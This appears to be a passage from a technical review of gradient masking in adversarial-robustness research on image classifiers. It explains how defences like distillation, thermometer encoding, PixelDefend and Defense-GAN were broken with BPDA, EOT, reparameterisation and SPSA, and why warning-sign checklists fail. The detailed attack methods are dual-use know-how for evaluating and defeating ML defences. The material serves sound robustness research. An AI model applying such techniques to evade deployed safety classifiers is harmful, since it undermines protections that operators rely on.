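But training at temperature 100 also changes the logits. It still rewards confident answers, and the network can only give them by making its logits about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the mean total size of the logits on MNIST was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. If the top logit leads by 5 after division by 100, it leads by 500 when the division stops, which is far more than is needed for every component of the gradient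 to round to zero. Saturation also explains the factor of $10^{30}$, which needs a lead of only about 69.

To restore the gradients, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing them. With two other small changes, their attack gave 96.4% of images a chosen wrong label by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and had to change more pixels. (They note that this comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.)

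In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built attacks that work on the logits directly. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10, under three measures of distance. In the original experiments on MNIST, the older attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. When Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature, the distance their new $\ell_2$ attack needed was unrelated to it, with a correlation of −0.05. Raising the temperature had therefore made the older attack fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

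Even a simple attack can avoid the problem. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, gets past distillation. A likely reason is that the gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the class's predicted probability minus its label value. The target class has a probability near 0 and a label value of 1, while the correct class has a probability near 1 and a label value of 0, so both components have size close to 1, provided the code computes the loss directly from the logits.

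Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make ordinary FGSM work on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they did not know why, and it remains unexplained. But FGSM examples from an undistilled substitute model fooled distilled networks at every temperature that Papernot and colleagues tested.

### Masking that a model learns in training

Distillation masks gradients through the way it handles the logits. Adversarial training has no such step, but a network trained against a one-step attack can learn to mask its gradients.

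Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how. Training tries to make the loss on FGSM examples small, and a flexible network can achieve this in two very different ways. It can be robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss. Or it can make FGSM a bad attack:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y).$$

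A network trained on FGSM examples can learn to weaken the attack because FGSM computes those examples from the network's own gradient. If the loss surface bends sharply next to each training image, the gradient there points away from the damaging changes, and FGSM produces examples that are easy to classify. The training loss is then as low as it would be if the network were robust. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

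They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that another team had trained on a one-step attack similar to FGSM, with a budget of 16/256. They also added a small random step before the gradient step to escape the bend near the image, within the same total budget. A second network, Inception ResNet v2, had the same kind of training.

| Network | Unaltered images | One-step attack | Random step, then one-step attack |
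|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 78.0% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 78.0% | 73.4% | 35.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 80.2% | 78.6% | 62.5% |

The random step lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points and that of the adversarially trained Inception v3 by about 38. On the adversarially trained network, starting with the random step was also more effective than taking two gradient steps, which left 41.7% accuracy.

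The gradient's average size was 0.17 in the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one, so it had not vanished. But one-step and multi-step attacks changed the input in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, down from 0.13 in the ordinary network. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0.) One-step examples built on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other, undefended networks, as one would expect if it had learned to produce weak attacks.

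Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A handwritten-digit classifier trained this way correctly classified over 90% of examples from that attack, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues added training examples built on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model in training cannot affect. This improved robustness to transfer attacks, but the networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with several steps.

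### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training was attractive because it requires little computation, and Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that it can work. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255, varying the starting point and step size, and tested the networks with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| FGSM training | Unaltered images | Under PGD |
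|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With a random start and a moderate step, FGSM training matched methods that need much more computation. With a step of 16/255, which pushes every pixel to the edge of the allowed range whatever the starting point, robustness disappeared. Wong and colleagues called this failure catastrophic overfitting and suggested that the model adapts to a restricted set of changes, such as those at the edge.

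The results for early stopping show that the networks had some robustness and then lost it. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) follows one such run on CIFAR-10. Around the thirteenth epoch, or pass through the training data, accuracy on the test images suddenly collapsed under 10-step PGD and rose under FGSM. Accuracy under FGSM also rose on the training images, because the network had overfitted to the attack. Ordinary overfitting would have improved results on the training images but worsened them on the test images. Anyone who monitored training with FGSM alone would have seen an improvement just as the network lost its robustness.

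A random start may only delay the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 epochs, and a faster variant based on FGSM collapsed after about 180.

Changing the attack's loss function can also expose masking. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) tests a method that hides parts of the input during training. The resulting networks strongly resisted PGD attacks that used cross-entropy. An automated version of PGD with the DLR loss, which compares logits instead of probabilities, cut one network's accuracy to 1.28%. Adding a logit regularisation term to training raised accuracy under the same attack to 43.29%.

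### Masking by accident

Masking can also come from a line of code that does nothing mathematically. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke in their 2020 work combines several classifiers, each trained on a slightly different task, and picks the class whose code best matches their joint output. Its code applies a sigmoid to each classifier's output, takes a logarithm, and feeds the result to a softmax. Cross-entropy then takes another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues describe the effect as applying

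$$g(y) = \log(\exp(y)) = y,$$

which changes nothing on paper. By the chain rule its slope is $\frac{1}{\exp(y)} \cdot \exp(y) = 1$. But in single precision $\exp(-110)$ is zero, so the computer has to multiply infinity by zero, which is undefined. For large positive $y$ the exponential overflows instead.

The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a ten-class model can classify at most about one in ten correctly. The defence's designers noted that accuracy fell as the budget grew and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

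Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and used a loss based on logits. Accuracy at 0.031 fell below 20%. They then attacked towards each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, and counted an attack as successful if any of its steps fooled the model. This brought accuracy under 5%. Most of the reported robustness therefore came from a numerical error, and the rest from an attack that was not thorough enough.

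Gradients can be useless to an attacker even when a model has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and the models became extremely confident. One of them, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

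They traced the cause by working through the final layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar images, both showing artificial marks designed to lie close to the border between a filled bubble and an empty one. For one image, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1, a difference of about 37. The probability of the wrong class was about $10^{-16}$, and the gradient was nonzero. For the other image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a difference of about 98. The probability of the wrong class should have been about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, but it was computed as zero, and so was the gradient. Starting the attack from a random point does not reliably help, because the gradient can also be zero at later steps.

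Mahmood and colleagues also ran attacks with an unlimited budget on the ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks and on another also trained on the ambiguous artificial ones. These attacks could replace any image with any other, so accuracy should have dropped to zero.

| Attack with an unlimited budget | Trained on clear marks only | Trained on clear and ambiguous marks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 16.6% |
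| Automated PGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 64.4% |
| Automated PGD, difference between the logits | 0% | 0% |

The last row uses a two-class version of the DLR loss, which is the difference between the logits. This loss does not use the softmax, so its gradient does not vanish when the model is confident.

The two networks differed greatly in robustness at realistic budgets. At 16/255, the network trained on ambiguous marks had 64.7% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the logit attack. The network trained only on clear marks had 100% and 99.5%. Those two scores are close, but the 100% alone would not show that the network was robust, because an attack with no gradient to follow would have given the same score either way.

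## How were defences with obfuscated gradients broken?

Athalye and colleagues broke defences with obfuscated gradients by replacing the useless gradient with one that could guide an attack. They used the gradient of a smooth approximation for shattered gradients, an average for random gradients, and a change of variables for vanishing or exploding gradients. Uesato and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Their main tool estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the defence obscures it.

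### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

Many defences put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier. The designer wants $g$ to remove an attacker's changes and otherwise leave the picture alone, so $g(x) \approx x$. If $g$ has a useful slope, backpropagating through the whole model is often enough to break the defence. If it doesn't, the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A function that returns its input unchanged has slope 1, so the attacker computes the gradient as though $g$ had slope 1 too. Writing $L(u)$ for the classifier's loss on a picture $u$, the approximation at the current image $\hat{x}$ is

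$$\nabla_x L(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_u L(u)\Big|_{u=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the real preprocessing on $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change $\hat{x}$.

Suppose $g$ rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and the perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so the true gradient is zero, as it was with rounded logits. With BPDA, the attacker raises a pixel if the classifier's loss rises with the rounded value. Raising a pixel from 0.43 to 0.461 takes it past 0.45, so its rounded value jumps from 0.4 to 0.5. A pixel at 0.41 can only reach 0.441, which still rounds to 0.4. BPDA predicts a change of 0.031 for both pixels, but the actual changes are 0.1 and 0.

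Over many pixels these errors cancel. Take the earlier linear score, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and round its input. If the pixel values are spread evenly between the rounding thresholds, about 31% of them are close enough to cross one in the direction the attacker wants. Each of these 964 pixels changes by 0.1 after rounding and shifts the score by 0.001, for a total of

$$3072 \times \frac{8/255}{0.1} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96.$$

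This is the same shift that the attacker could cause without the rounding.

The general form of BPDA works for a step anywhere in the network, including one whose output looks nothing like its input. The attacker finds a differentiable function that resembles the step and uses it on the backward pass, while the forward pass still runs the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Because each BPDA iteration is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more iterations than an ordinary one. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

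### Expectation over Transformation

If a defence transforms its input at random, the gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss over all the transformations $t$ that the defence might draw from its distribution $T$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_i(x)).$$

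The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw $k$ transformations, compute a gradient for each, and average them. The attacker draws new transformations at every step, because reusing the same $k$ might produce an image that fools the model only under those.

Randomness also makes a successful attack harder to define, because the model may misclassify the same image on one run and not on the next. For the two defences that relied mainly on randomness, Athalye and colleagues also reported results in which an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

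### Reparameterisation

Some defences run an optimisation loop that replaces the input with a similar picture from a set the defence regards as normal. Backpropagating through the loop gives vanishing or exploding gradients. The attacker can avoid it by finding a differentiable function $h$ that produces only pictures the loop leaves unchanged, which means that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Setting $x = h(z)$ gives

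$$\nabla_z L\big(g(h(z))\big) = \nabla_z L\big(h(z)\big),$$

and the loop has disappeared from the calculation. The attacker searches over $z$ instead of over pixels.

In a toy example, pictures have two pixels, and the defence replaces each picture with the nearest one whose pixels are equal. The function $h(z) = (z, z)$ produces only pictures with equal pixels, so the attacker can search over the single number $z$ and ignore how the defence finds the nearest picture.

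### Estimating the slope from outputs

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an optimisation method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It minimises the margin $J$ between the correct class's logit and the highest other one. The attacker picks a random direction $v$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, runs the model on two pictures a small distance $\delta$ either way along it, and computes

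$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v.$$

After averaging many such estimates, the attacker takes a step that lowers the margin, then projects the image back into the allowed set, as in PGD.

For a linear margin $J(x) = w^\top x$, the estimate is $(w^\top v)\,v$, and its component for pixel $i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i = w_i + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j v_j v_i.$$

The sum averages to zero over random directions, which leaves the true slope $w_i$. But a single estimate is almost useless, because with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the sum has a typical size of about 0.55, or 55 times the slope. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 estimates at each step. In this example, that reduces the noise to about 0.006 and gives the right sign for about 95% of the pixels.

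SPSA can cross flat regions because it changes each pixel by a finite amount, $\delta$. If the model rounds pixels to multiples of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.01$, about a fifth of the pixels round to different values in the two pictures it compares, so the outputs differ even though the gradient is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know that the model rounds anything.

The disadvantage is that this takes a lot of computation. On an undefended ImageNet network with 75% accuracy, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29% when it averaged 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. Natural evolution strategies, a similar method, gave nearly identical results. A third method, zero-order optimisation, reduced accuracy only to 10% with 8,192 estimates. An evaluator who stopped at 256 estimates would have overestimated the robustness of a network that had no defence.

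### The nine defences from ICLR 2018

To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues tested defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference had accepted 13 papers on defences, and they chose the nine that argued for robustness to white-box attackers without a proof. The defences they left out included two that had proofs, as well as ensemble adversarial training, whose designers had argued only for black-box security.

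Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under its designers' threat model. The attacker knew the weights, the defence and the distribution of any random choices, but not the individual draws. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 they attacked the whole test set, and for ImageNet they ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random images. If a defence's designers had used both MNIST and another dataset, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the other dataset. They said in their conference talk that they had first reproduced the original results with the original attacks, and had shown their own results to the defences' designers.

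| Defence | Dataset and budget | Designers' figure | After attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, normalised $\ell_2$ 0.01 | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA, EOT |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | No accuracy figure | 5% | High-confidence examples |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | No comparable figure | 0% | EOT |
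| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 0.005 per pixel | 92–99% | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% | PGD |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 0.015 | 16% | 15% | Iterative gradient attack |

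The first seven defences rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not substantially lower the figures for the two forms of adversarial training. (Cascade adversarial training builds some of its training examples on a previously trained network. Its figure is low because its designers had already used a strong attack.)

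In the original table, the scores for thermometer encoding, input transformations, random resizing and PixelDefend have an asterisk. Their designers also proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the scores are for each defence alone. Defense-GAN has two asterisks because the idea behind it has 0% accuracy under attack, but errors in implementing it left the actual system with 55%.

Athalye and colleagues argued that several weak defences rarely make a strong one, unless there is a reason to think they cover each other's weaknesses. They agreed that they had usually attacked the parts of a defence one at a time, and that they had not usually tried adding adversarial training. A defence with several parts could still survive even if each part fails separately, but thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, which they did test in combination, support their view.

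### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues, in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ of the list is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Buckman and colleagues encoded each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the linear behaviour that their co-author Goodfellow had proposed as the cause of adversarial examples. They reported consistently higher accuracy on adversarial examples across four image datasets, with no loss on ordinary images.

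Since a list of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, they designed their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, to search over the discrete codes. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to 50% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. Adversarial training with seven steps of this attack raised accuracy to 80%. But in their own tests, adversarial examples built on a different, adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without access to the model had done better than their white-box attack.

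For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues approximated the code with

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding them up gives the true code. The first six entries rise at the same rate as the pixel, so the backward pass adds up the network's gradients for those entries and ignores the last four. This approximation is crude because it ignores, for instance, that the seventh entry would switch on if the pixel passed 0.7.

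It was good enough to reduce the accuracy of the network without adversarial training to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. The accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. Plain adversarial training, with no encoding, kept 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack used in training. Learning to withstand that attack did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

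### Randomness and transformations

Random resizing and padding enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels across and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. The designers' strongest attack targeted 21 fixed combinations of size and position, and left the network 32.8% accurate on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

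EOT needs only a sample of the 12,528 combinations at each step. Using fresh samples, Athalye and colleagues found an image that fooled the model ten times out of ten for every target label they tried. They concluded that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed combinations.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of each layer's activations to zero. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used an attack with many steps and summed the gradients from ten random draws at each step. They also had to fix a numerical fault in which division by numbers very close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. At 0.031, it was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the input ten times out of ten.

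The input transformations were five ways of altering an image before classifying it:

- cropping and rescaling, which is random and fell to EOT;
- reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG compression, which fell to BPDA with slope 1;
- deleting random pixels and filling them in again, and quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. These needed both techniques.

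The designers' white-box attacks had failed, and they thought it "particularly crucial" to a strong defence that the attacker not know the random draws. EOT succeeded without that knowledge. The designers replied to Athalye and colleagues that the defence may be stronger if the attacker does not fully know the quilting process. That may be true, but it would be a claim about a narrower threat model.

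### A detector that was not meant as a defence

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $k$ neighbours, measured on the activations of one of the network's layers, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

LID is large when an input's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. The method's designers found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary images, and trained a detector on the difference. They then tried to evade the detector with an attack that jointly minimised the size of the change, the classification loss and a penalty for high LID, but the attack never succeeded.

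Athalye and colleagues traced this failure to the penalty. Its gradient gives a direction relative to the current nearest neighbours, but a successful attack may need different ones. They dropped the penalty, ignored the detector, and built adversarial examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence. With a budget of 0.015, these examples cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

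The designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended the detector only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues accepted this but thought others might be tempted to use the detector as a defence. Their result also casts doubt on the designers' finding that adversarial examples in general have high LID, which may instead be a by-product of certain attacks.

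### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend "purifies" each input by changing its pixels one after another, within a limit, to make the image more probable according to a generative model. Its designers believed that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions of low probability, and they considered an attack on the complete system impractical because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients. BPDA avoids backpropagating through the purification by treating it as having slope 1, and this attack reduced accuracy to 9%. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

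Uesato and colleagues tested the belief that adversarial examples have low probability. They built a detector that flagged low-probability images, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images. It caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples that PGD produced without taking the detector into account. They then added the image's probability to the attack's objective and ran PGD again. The detector caught none of the new examples, which were typically more probable than the original images.

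Defense-GAN (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) also replaces the input with a more normal picture, but it uses a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. It searches for the $z$ that minimises $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$, taking 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, and classifies $G(z)$ in place of $x$. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa argued that this search loop makes gradient attacks hard. For one MNIST classifier, accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with 25 steps and 98.8% with 200, which they took as evidence that a longer loop is more robust. But FGSM examples built on substitute models, with the same budget, reduced that classifier's accuracy to between 91% and 93%, so the longer loop may only have weakened the white-box attack.

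Athalye and colleagues first attacked an ideal version of Defense-GAN that always finds the nearest picture the generator can produce. They used reparameterisation with $h = G$ and searched for a $z$ whose picture was close to the original but misclassified, which worked on every image. The average $\ell_2$ distance from the original was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for a classifier with no defence, so even the ideal version would make adversarial examples only moderately harder to reach.

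The real system withstood this attack because its loop is imperfect. Even when the generator can produce a picture exactly, the loop often returns a slightly different one, which the classifier may get right. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55% at a distance of about 4.0 (0.0051 per pixel). They listed Defense-GAN as an open challenge in their talk.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met that challenge in a version revised in 2019. They combined reparameterisation with EOT, treating the loop's error as random noise $\tau$ added to the generator's picture:

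$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[M\!\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051.$$

Here $M$ is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and 784 is the number of pixels. The attack looks for a picture that fools the classifier even after the loop has shifted it slightly. Accuracy fell from 55% to 3%, with the same budget and the same version of the defence. Athalye and colleagues had run the loop for 20,000 steps instead of 200, so Jalal and colleagues also attacked the defence with its original settings. Because the shorter loop's output varies more from run to run, they tried several noise sizes for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%.

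### The same problem under independent tests

Uesato and colleagues reimplemented the defences they tested and standardised the conditions, so their starting figures differ from the designers' own.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Attack like the original | Stronger attack | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | Under 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
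| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradients averaged over the randomness |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole model |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

They could test PixelDefend on only 100 images because each run of the model includes the slow purification step. They warned that this slowness is itself a form of obscurity, since a longer attack might find more errors.

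The guided denoiser, a neural network that removes adversarial changes from an image before classification, had won a public competition in which it faced more than 100 black-box attacks. Its designers had called one of their tests white-box, but they had built the adversarial examples on the classifier without the denoiser, so they hadn't used the full model's gradients. The denoiser is differentiable and nothing obscured those gradients, so Uesato and colleagues didn't need SPSA or any other special technique. They ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

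Uesato and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which they did not expect to be obscured, to check whether the network had learned to mask its gradients. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD overall, and it fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", but it is consistent with PGD coming close to finding the worst case on adversarially trained networks.

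## How can one tell a robust model from a weak attack?

Comparing attacks, as Uesato and colleagues did with SPSA and PGD, has become a common check on robustness evaluations. It can expose a weak attack but cannot show that an attack is strong enough.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masked gradients. In each, a search does worse than an alternative it should at least match.

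- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if PGD does worse, it has probably got stuck at a poor local optimum.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can use every black-box method, so a better result without gradients means that the gradients are misleading. Thermometer encoding showed this sign in its designers' own tests.
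- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on fewer than 100% of images. Such an attacker can replace any picture with a picture of something else, so an adversarial example always exists. The ballot classifier that stayed 100% accurate under unlimited PGD is an extreme case.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
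- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change that a small budget allows is also available under a larger one, so success should never fall, and a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful.

A warning sign is evidence of a weak attack, but the model may still be robust. The evaluator has to fix the attack and measure again.

### Why the absence of warning signs proves nothing

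Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case of masking. The signs come from comparing attacks with one another, which doesn't show how far the best attack is from the worst allowed change. Suppose a model's robust accuracy is zero, but masking weakens every attack, so that PGD leaves 40% accuracy, FGSM 60% and a black-box attack 70%. The attacks rank in the expected order, even though PGD, the strongest of them, overestimates robust accuracy by 40 points.

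Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a published defence that behaves like this. They cite eight papers that used the five signs as a checklist and took a clean result as proof that a defence did not depend on masking. One of the eight introduced Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the amount during adversarial training. This defence shows none of the five signs.

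Popovic and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs with and without the noise. They then attacked them with ten-step PGD, and attacked the noisy networks again with EOT, averaging the gradient over 5 or 25 random draws. These are the results for one version of the defence, with noise in the weights:

| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
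| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At a budget of 4/255, the noise seemed to raise the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by nearly ten points, but the noisy network's true accuracy under attack was at least six points below the noiseless network's measured score. PGD with EOT brought the noisy network below the noiseless network's score in all 16 configurations tested. The networks do have some robustness, presumably from the adversarial training.

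The checklist likely showed no warning signs because noise weakens every gradient step without changing which attack is stronger. Ten noisy steps still do more damage than one, and a larger budget still helps. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but say even this may not cover every case.

Masking without random noise can also go undetected by the list. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran several attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, including AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One attack had no limit on perturbation size, and the rest had a budget of 8/255.

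| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, unlimited budget | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |

The gradient-clipping network, whose training limited the size of each weight update, shows none of the signs in this table. PGD beats both FGSM and SPSA, and unbounded PGD always succeeds, but ordinary PGD overestimates the network's robustness by 11.5 points. Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, looks almost as normal. SPSA beats PGD by only half a point, and PGD is stronger at a perturbation size of 16/255, but the model's accuracy is 28.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

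Gomes proposes another warning sign, a large gap between a one-step attack and a much stronger one. All three masked networks in the table have this gap. With feature scattering, the gap is only four points when the stronger attack is PGD, but 32.5 points when it is AutoAttack. An evaluator would already need a strong attack to notice the problem.

### The same inference in 2026

Some researchers still treat the absence of signs of gradient masking as evidence of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that compare each input with stored training examples, and faster approximations that use random features. For approximations to the Gaussian kernel, SPSA consistently left higher accuracy than PGD, and from this the researchers concluded that there was no gradient masking. For example, on pictures of clothing with a perturbation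 budget of 8/255, one such classifier kept 49.2% accuracy under SPSA and 42.9% under PGD.

These figures show only that SPSA is the weaker attack on that model, and a weaker black-box attack can miss more masking. In another of their results, a Gaussian support vector machine (a type of kernel classifier) on Japanese characters kept 71.1% accuracy at 32/255 under SPSA and 13.7% under PGD. If masked gradients had held accuracy under PGD at 60%, SPSA would still have been weaker, and the check would have given the same result.

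The same comparison gave the opposite result for random features that approximate a different kernel, the Laplacian. One classifier kept 84.6% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but only 30.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues warn against trusting the PGD figure. They blame the distribution of the random frequencies, which includes some extremely large ones. Features with such frequencies oscillate rapidly as the input changes, so the gradient at a point poorly predicts their behavior a little further away.

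*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks three of the signs for a new network module. The black-box attack Square was weaker than all the white-box attacks, which the paper counts in the module's favour. But Square would also be weaker if all these attacks had missed most of the adversarial examples.

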